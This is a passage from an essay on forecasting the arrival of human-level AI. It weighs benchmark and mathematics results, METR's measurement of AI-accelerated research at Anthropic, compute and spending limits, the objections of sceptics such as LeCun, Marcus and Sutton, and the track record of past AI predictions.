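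METR's *Featured Research* summarises a study of nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, where horizons grew at rates generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. This makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to software. But these are benchmarks too, and in fields where AI started far behind, it will stay behind if horizons grow at similar rates. The trend is good evidence that AI will soon do much longer programming tasks. To predict human-level AI from it, a forecaster also has to assume that a job is little more than a series of long tasks.

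### Progress on many tests at once

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure. Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing the scores so that the gap between them best predicts the model's results on the test. Epoch AI can then compare models that never took the same test, as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never played each other.

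GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, but it did.

The index shows broad improvement, but no score on it marks human level. Fifteen points are meaningful only relative to the tests Epoch includes, and those tests leave out whatever is hard to grade. A forecaster can extend the trend to 2030 and still not know what a model with the projected score could do.

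AI models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% in roughly the first nine months of 2025. According to Todd, it reached 40% by the end of that year and 94% by September 2026.

Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the model's odds of answering correctly. A model that scores 2% gets about 49 questions wrong for each one it gets right, and a model that scores 4% gets about 24 wrong. Further doublings of the odds raise the score to about 8%, 14%, 25% and 40%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see almost nothing happen at first and then a sudden jump, even though the model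 has improved steadily.

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later, when GPT-6 Astra took the test. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and had cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished between strong models.

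Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. A high score can therefore reflect memory as well as ability. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no known answers to leak.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October the company released hundreds more results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

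Mathematicians have checked these results to different degrees:

| Claim | Announced | Checking reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI, September | No formal validation by late October, and it could take several years |
| Hundreds of other results | OpenAI, October | Many have computer-checkable proofs; OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Two organisations certified the statement and the proof on 21 November |
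| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | The certificate does not cover it |

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but experts must also confirm that the program states the right problem and relies on no hidden assumptions.

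The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, addressed both points. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that several proof checkers, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false argument. This is stronger evidence than a few referees reading the proof and finding no mistake, which is the usual check on a new theorem.

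Even with the certificate, no human yet fully understands the proof, which ran to about 17 million lines, according to James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford. He was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

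By Alpöge's account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The result is evidence that a mathematician with an AI can now do what generations of mathematicians could not. It does not show how well Claude would have chosen the approach by itself, which is important for forecasting the automation of research.

### Why checkable answers matter

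Mathematics has an advantage that most work lacks, because a computer can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Lean will find the valid proof among the failures. If the model also has a 1% chance of writing an excellent business plan, 500 attempts will produce about five excellent plans, but someone will have to pick them out from the other 495.

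Checking also helps in training. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. In Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that this method could reach expert performance "given the right feedback loop", but that researchers had shown this conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise found the most striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

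Prose, for example, is harder to grade. In late November 2026, the week after the Riemann proof, Zvi wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. He takes very short timelines seriously, so he has no obvious reason to play down what models can do. A forecaster who infers from the Riemann proof that AI will soon write good novels or run a company well is assuming that skill in mathematics transfers to those tasks, which the mathematical results do not test.

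Confident forecasters have two replies. The first is that laboratories can often replace a missing answer key with a substitute, such as another model that marks the work against a list of criteria, though the results depend on how good the marking is. The second is that AI may not need to be good at everything at first. Much of AI research is easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a training method lowers a model's loss. If AI becomes very good at that work, it might help solve the problems that limit it in other areas.

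### How AI could speed up its own development

Tom Davidson modelled this feedback in *What A Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten summarises in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI that does a small share of AI research brings the next system slightly sooner, that system does a larger share, and progress gets faster. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

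Whether the process really speeds up depends on how hard further improvements are to find. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much the same chips can achieve with it. R is the research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because the more researchers there are, the more they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each improvement becomes once people have made the easy ones.

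If R stays the same, growth slows as S rises. A laboratory with only human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. But suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Each improvement takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger, even with no human slowing the work down. If the first doubling of S takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, and about three and a half years when the two values are swapped. Nobody knows either exponent accurately, so people who agree on everything else can reasonably disagree about an intelligence explosion.

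The equation also assumes that AI supplies all the effort, which it does not yet do. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models produced these ratings. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation from the figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

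If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain must come from AI that helps people with the work they still lead.

### How much faster are the researchers?

That help is hard to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies coding agents alone let each researcher get more than twice as much done. He assumed that each line of code is as useful as before and that code has not become more long-winded. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If a model writes twice as many lines for the same job, for instance, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in jobs done.

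An experiment would be better evidence, but the people who expect the most from AI are reluctant to join METR's, which let developers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and forbade it on others. METR (2026) found that developers who did join also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers now also run several agents at once, according to another METR progress report (2026), so the time spent on a single task is less informative than it was.

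Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubted that the gain was that large. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) was harsher about a staff survey that the report used. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. METR was therefore already sceptical of this kind of claim before it went inside the company.

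### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and led to the report that changed many forecasts in November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and what might stop it. Its researchers saw training data, computing budgets, internal documents and the scores of three unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

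The unreleased models affect the result. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its pace did not lastingly change. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and the new models raised the figure to 1.9. According to the report, as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

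METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted a year. METR thought such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI contributing more afterwards. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current gain by weighing these alternatives and attributing the rest to AI, so the guess is less certain than the measurement of the gain itself.

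Staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

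The two numbers give very different values of λ. METR's estimates imply that AI has made research progress 1.72 times as fast. Ignoring β, λ is only about 0.22 if researchers really get 12 times as much done, because 12^0.22 ≈ 1.72, and about 0.78 if they get twice as much done. The higher the staff's estimates are, the less extra effort seems to help, and the less likely λ is to exceed β. Anyone who cites the twelvefold figure as a sign of an approaching explosion has to explain why so much extra productivity led to so little extra progress. The easiest explanation is that the staff overestimated their productivity.

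METR said its result might be too high because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to grade, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The result might also be too low, since further automation could speed up progress even more. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

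Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached the point of speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the company's safety policy together, thought they had already passed that point. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. In the same statement, he defended the heavy redactions, arguing that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

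### The limit set by computing power

The best direct objection to the feedback argument is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

The growth equation can include this. Suppose research effort depends on both the number of researchers L and the computing power for experiments K:

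R = L^a × K^(1 − a)

If better software increases L but K stays fixed, R rises only in proportion to S^a. Progress then accelerates only if a × λ is larger than β. With the earlier values of 0.8 for λ and 0.6 for β, which produced an explosion, and a value of 0.6 for a, the product is 0.48. This is less than 0.6, so progress slows down. The tenth doubling takes about two years instead of three and a half months.

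A confident forecaster can answer that more efficient training methods let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Better researchers may also choose their experiments more carefully. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform. The scaling laws of 2020 suggest that they often do, but laboratories still have to test some ideas at full size.

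METR looked for limits on AI progress and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or computing power for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic was buying more computing power throughout the period METR studied. The measured speed-up therefore shows that AI can help a company whose chip supply is growing, but the most dramatic forecasts depend on what happens when software improves much faster than chip supply.

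## Why guarded forecasters expect it later

Guarded forecasters disagree about what will slow AI progress. Some think today's models lack an ability that more training will not supply. Others expect money and electricity to run short, or expect firms to take decades to use what laboratories invent. Refuting one of these positions might not affect the others. Even so, people often describe guarded forecasters as one camp. In May 2026, for example, Mint put Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng on one side of the debate, and Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on the other.

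### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun thinks language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He decided to leave Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion to build an alternative to language models.

CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”*, a Vietnamese report, sets out the calculation behind this. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. That comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100, and a person would need several hundred thousand years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second:

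16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

On these figures, a small child has taken in as much data by looking around as a model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text holds only a small, abstract part of what people know, and that a model trained on text alone will not learn how objects behave.

Counting bytes makes the argument look stronger than it is. Two glimpses of the same room a second apart are almost identical, so much of the child's data is repetitive. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, although LeCun could answer that they learn it from touch and movement. Many recent models also train on pictures and video as well as text.

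LeCun answers that last point by arguing that the method of learning matters too. A toddler knows that a glass pushed off a table will fall, but nobody can predict the shape of every splinter. A model that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes computation on such unpredictable details. LeCun's *Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* instead converts each scene into a compact description and predicts the next description. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun's company is using this design for *world models*, which are meant to predict the consequences of actions.

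LeCun has long pointed out that language models can pass law exams, yet nobody sells a robot that can clear the table in a stranger's house. A robot that learned to do this using a scaled-up language model, with about as much practice as a teenager needs, would be strong evidence against his view. In November 2026, Ege Erdil did not expect robots to fold laundry at about human speed until 2027, so a robot that can learn to clear tables this way does not seem to exist yet.

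LeCun had already granted that language models are good with symbols, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute him. Even if OpenAI's model has solved a famous problem about fluid flow, that does not show whether it could do a physical task such as carrying a full bowl of soup. But AI research is also largely work with symbols, such as reading, writing code and comparing numbers. Language models that became good at it could help design the world models LeCun wants. He may therefore be right about the missing ability, and machines may still acquire it within a few years.

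### Marcus and unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks become unreliable when a case differs from their training examples. According to R&D World, he listed current failures in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025. Models mislabelled the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when the user wanted three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone who trusted them.

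In the same lecture he argued that scaling was running out. He said scaling laws are only observed trends and could fail, as Moore's law, the trend in the number of components on a chip, eventually did. He cited people's disappointment with Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence. Later results have weakened this argument. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as in the year before. Marcus could reply that much of the gain came from training by trial and reward and not from size alone, but the models still improved.

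Marcus's argument about unfamiliar cases is harder to judge. A proof that nobody had found before was not in the training data, so networks can do more than repeat what they have seen. But the models had practised on an enormous number of proofs, and the rules of logic are the same in every one. A fairer test would change familiar conditions slightly, as the altered *Breakout* game did and the proofs of 2026 did not. For example, it would count against Marcus if an AI ran a firm's payroll reliably and remained as reliable after the firm's software and the tax rules changed.

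Marcus's opponents accept part of his description. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI had arrived. He also said that models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. He expects that within a couple of years, even models' weakest skills will be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus thinks these weaknesses are structural, because predicting sequences is only one of the things a mind does.

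But Marcus's remedy is compatible with an earlier date. He recommends systems with specialised parts, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model proposes the steps of a proof and the Lean proof checker tests them. If laboratories keep adding such parts, AI progress might not slow down even if Marcus is right about pure language models.

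### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton wrote to Gary Marcus, "You were never alone, Gary", and saluted him for arguing that language models have limits. R&D World reported this as a public reversal, but Sutton's position changed less than that suggests. In 2019 he recommended methods that learn for themselves over methods that depend on human knowledge. A language model begins by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, so on his view it depends on human knowledge too.

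Sutton wants a machine that has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model can write what an expert baker would say about baking bread in an unfamiliar oven, but imitation training rewards it for sounding like the expert, whether or not the bread burns. Sutton's machine would predict that the loaf needs 40 minutes, find it burnt and change its expectations about that oven.

Laboratories now also train models by trial and reward, which is a form of experience. But this training normally stops when the company releases the model, and the model's parameters then stay fixed. In an interview in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about Sutton's view. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei found the difference puzzling but thought it probably did not matter. He said that a model starts as a blank slate in ways that a person does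 not, and that what it picks up during a long conversation falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

The strongest evidence against Sutton would be a model that surpassed the people it imitated without learning much from the results of its own attempts. The models' success in mathematics in 2026 does not show whether this is possible. Each side can claim that success, because the models began with human text, which Sutton considers a poor foundation, but also practised on problems whose answers a computer could check, which is close to what he recommends.

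### Karpathy, Patel and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy gave more practical reasons for his October 2025 estimate of a decade. He said that agents did not remember what people told them and lacked several other abilities, which researchers would have to add one by one. He had led Tesla's work on self-driving, where a good demonstration came years before a dependable product. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

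Patel had made the memory problem central to his own forecast. In a 2025 essay he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Most people are not very useful in their first week at a job, but they become valuable because they remember their mistakes.

Suppose that a new assistant and a model both get 70% of their tasks right in the first week. The assistant then eliminates a tenth of her remaining errors every week. After half a year her error rate is

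0.3 × 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.02

She now gets 98% right, while the model still gets 70%. The model may have been the better choice in the first week but a nuisance by the sixth month.

An AI that improved in this way over six months at one firm, without its developer retraining it, would remove the main obstacle that Patel described. Agents improved so much between late 2025 and 2026 that Karpathy himself now works differently, but most of the gains came with new models. Brockman described an engineer who could not get AI to do difficult systems work until a later version did it from a design document. Zvi adds that learning on the job is worth less if a new model replaces the old one every two months. That is a good reply for tasks that every firm does in the same way, but it does not address knowledge that only one firm has.

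Patel still thinks models have a learning problem, but he now expects superintelligence sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put it at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected it by 2030. Later that month he still said that models were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor." He expects automated researchers to solve the learning problem, because laboratories can measure progress in AI research and good learning methods tend to be useful far beyond their first purpose. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to improve machine translation.

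Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does, because a laboratory can use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

A reader named Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to decide what to measure, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers could time how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or train one only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity. These would be good tests of learning, but they partly support Wu's objection, since a person had to think of them.

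### How long spending can keep growing

Some guarded forecasters think current methods might succeed with enough computing power but doubt that the supply can keep growing so fast. Spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy, which cannot continue indefinitely. If spending is S today, grows by a fraction g each year and cannot exceed a ceiling C, the growth can last for

ln(C / S) / ln(1 + g) years

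Suppose, in round numbers, that companies spend $700 billion a year on AI data centres and that the world's output is $120 trillion. The formula gives these waits:

| Ceiling on yearly spending | At 75% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output ($2.4 trillion) | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 5% of world output ($6 trillion) | 3.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 10% of world output ($12 trillion) | 5.1 years | 10.8 years |

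Nobody knows the true ceiling, but at the faster rate it hardly matters. Raising it from 5% to 10% of world output would delay reaching it by only 15 months.

Physical limits could come sooner than financial ones, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined limits on power, chips and data, and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that the computation used in the largest training runs could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. This gives reason to doubt predictions of an imminent halt, but also to expect slower growth in the 2030s.

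Ord adds that some recent progress came from a gain that laboratories can make only once. If training by trial and reward takes 1% of a model's computing budget, a laboratory can increase it tenfold and use only 9% more computing in total. Once this training takes half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that laboratories were approaching the point where further increases would require far more computing.

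Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns like these also weaken the research feedback loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

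The usual reply is that better methods get more out of each chip. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If computation also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect equals a tenfold increase in computing power about every 11 months. If growth in computation then dropped to 30% a year while methods kept improving at the same rate, the same gain would take 21 months. Progress would continue at about half the speed.

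That estimate is uncertain. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put the tenfold increase 14 to 32 months away. The calculation also assumes that slower growth in computing power would not slow the search for better methods.

The source of the improvements is also unclear. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training. Most of the gain came from filtering text more carefully and from *synthetic data*, or AI-generated examples. This supports the confident forecasters' view, because machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues, however, that synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers.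 In other areas, AI will have to learn more from each example, which probably requires new methods.

The spending ceiling could also rise. If AI could do a large share of paid work, investors would be willing to spend more than 5% of today's output on it. The ceiling therefore delays human-level AI mainly if spending reaches it before AI becomes that valuable. Someone who takes this argument seriously may give AGI a good chance of arriving by about 2030 and a much lower chance in each later year. Their median could be late even though they think AGI could arrive very soon.

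### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. They compare AI mainly with electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, the first use of those products, and reorganising firms around them. They argue that fast invention does not make the later stages equally fast.

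Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which required new skills and often new managers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals will want evidence that a system is safe, and a five-year study of patients can't be completed in a month, however intelligent the system is. Narayanan defended this position against Daniel Kokotajlo in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025).

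Confident forecasters reply that AI needs less reorganisation than electricity did. A company can copy software in seconds, and an AI that does everything a remote employee does could use the same email and spreadsheets. It could also help with the reorganisation. The reply is strong if AI becomes as flexible as an employee. But a system that never learns how a particular office works would still need people to rebuild the office around it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument partly depends on Patel's.

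Erdil's argument concerns the whole economy. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes the view he and Tamay Besiroglu, his start-up co-founder, held in 2025. They expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion was implausible, partly because AI would also need many other inventions and much more hardware. But they also thought the economy would eventually double every year or two.

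A simple model shows how these views fit together. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Machines take over a share a of the work at no cost, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Output can then rise to at most

1 / (1 − a)

times its old level. Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Going from 90% to 99% therefore has as large an effect as the first 90% did. A brilliant automated researcher might cover only a small share of the tasks, and the explosive growth comes at the end, when machines can also lay cables and repair pumps.

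Even an AI laboratory has tasks like this. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may write all of a laboratory's code some time before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

The argument's weakness is that automated researchers would also work on the remaining tasks, including building better robots. How long those tasks take would therefore depend partly on how good the researchers are. Erdil has since moved his median forecast much earlier, so he has not treated the remaining tasks as a fixed delay.

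### What firms had done by 2026

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. According to Zvi, Amodei said in February 2026 that this had happened at Anthropic but not yet across the software industry. Zvi thinks the prediction was "clearly wrong". The case also illustrates diffusion, since the company that built the ability was using it while most other firms were not.

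AI use can be uneven even inside a laboratory. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. A reader who uses AI every day at work told Patel that his own experience was nothing like what Patel described. One reader's experience is weak evidence, but both accounts may be true, since one concerns the people who build the technology and the other an ordinary workplace.

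Output has risen less than activity. At Anthropic, for example, the amount of merged code rose eightfold while progress became only 1.9 times as fast. Code and progress are different quantities, but Erdil's argument predicts a gap this large when AI speeds up one task but not others.

The employment figures are harder to interpret. By May 2026, 147 technology companies had laid off 111,173 people that year, according to Mint. Meta was cutting nearly 8,000 jobs while it increased its spending on AI. A company may lay off staff because AI does their work, because it needs money for chips, or because it hired too many people earlier. A count of layoffs also leaves out hiring at other firms. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

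The best evidence against slow diffusion is the growth of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, since it shows that customers can start paying for AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect those customers to take longer to reorganise their work. If large firms outside the technology industry began running whole departments with AI within a year or two of a suitable product becoming available, that would be strong evidence against their view.

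Someone can accept nearly everything the confident forecasters say about capability and still expect slow change. For example, the director of an insurance company might believe that AI will be able to assess any claim by 2028, but expect to spend two years getting regulators to approve a system, three years testing it on small claims, and another five replacing old computers and contracts. She would then expect her claims department to change completely in 2038. Her forecast could sound ten years later than Kokotajlo's even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

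### Whether past failures justify a discount

Marcus told his audience at the Royal Society that for a quarter of a century researchers had been promising him a solution "next year with a little bit more data". Many guarded forecasters argue more broadly that confident predictions about AI have failed since the 1950s. Muehlhauser investigated whether today's forecasters should correct for those failures. He found some support for the usual account of early overconfidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, recalled that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

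There are fewer independent failures than the list of quotations suggests. The founders knew one another and shared the same reasons for confidence, so ten of their predictions count as something closer to one failure than to ten. The boom in expert systems was mostly about commercial products, and few researchers at the time expected human-level machines to follow soon. Laplace's *rule of succession*, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives

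(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After one failed attempt, the chance that the next confident generation is right is one in three. After three, it is one in five. These estimates are only a starting point because they use no evidence about the technology. But even on the record alone, a forecaster should not treat the chance as negligible. Any invention that eventually worked would also have had a record of failure beforehand.

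Methods, measurement and funding have all changed since the founders' time. The founders usually wrote a new program for each kind of problem, and success in one area helped little in the next. A single modern model can translate, write code and prove theorems. The early programs failed because nobody could write down enough rules, an objection that does not apply to a system that learns from data. Marcus and LeCun have had to find different objections, which suggests that the old ones no longer work.

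Today's forecasters can also extend several series of test scores, which Simon and Newell did not have when they made their predictions in 1957. But the best measurements cover only tasks with clear answers.

Far more money goes into AI now than in the 1950s and early 1960s. American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade before 1964. At $7,000 a day each, a hundred OpenAI researchers would use up that sum in 23 days, or in about eight months after adjusting for a tenfold rise in prices. More money pays for more experiments, which makes success more likely, but it also gives more people a reason to exaggerate. Marcus calls the spending "a trillion dollar bet". Expert systems kept working after the companies that sold them failed, and research today could likewise slow while the technology was still improving if investors lost confidence.

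Always doubting confident forecasts would also have led to mistakes. Doubt would have been right about the founders' forecasts but wrong in 2014, when a leading Go programmer thought a machine needed another ten years. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, concedes that forecasters have "repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he could be doing the same. Brooks recommends Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law fits Edmund Berkeley's forecast of machines that take dictation, but it can't be used to tell which of today's predicted dates fall in the short run.

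The historical argument is most useful when a forecaster extrapolates from tasks that AI has mastered to tasks that nobody has tested. The founders went wrong by extrapolating from theorems and checkers to all of human intelligence. A forecast that AI will write nearly all software by 2028 extends progress that people can already observe, so the founders' failure is only a weak reason to doubt it. Their failure is a much stronger reason to doubt that AI will do every job by 2030, because that forecast also depends on success with code and proofs carrying over to nursing, plumbing and running a company.

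## Whose forecasts have come true, and whether results change minds

The founders' famous failed forecasts can't show how well forecasters do in general. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for a pattern in a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He also sorted the forecasters into experts and non-experts.

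### Always about twenty years away

The experts' dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, but forecasts of 16 to 25 years in the future were especially common. They made up 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. One common explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound important but can't be proved wrong during that researcher's career.

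Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The similarity between experts and non-experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With groups of 62 and 33, chance could hide a real difference of 20 percentage points. Muehlhauser objected that about 70% of a similar collection came from three narrow groups, whose members had often influenced each other. Forecasts of the same length can also differ greatly in accuracy. A forecast of "twenty years" was badly wrong in 1965, but in 2010 it meant 2030, a date many confident forecasters would accept today. The predicted wait also varies, and in AI Impacts' surveys it fell from 45 years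 to 18.

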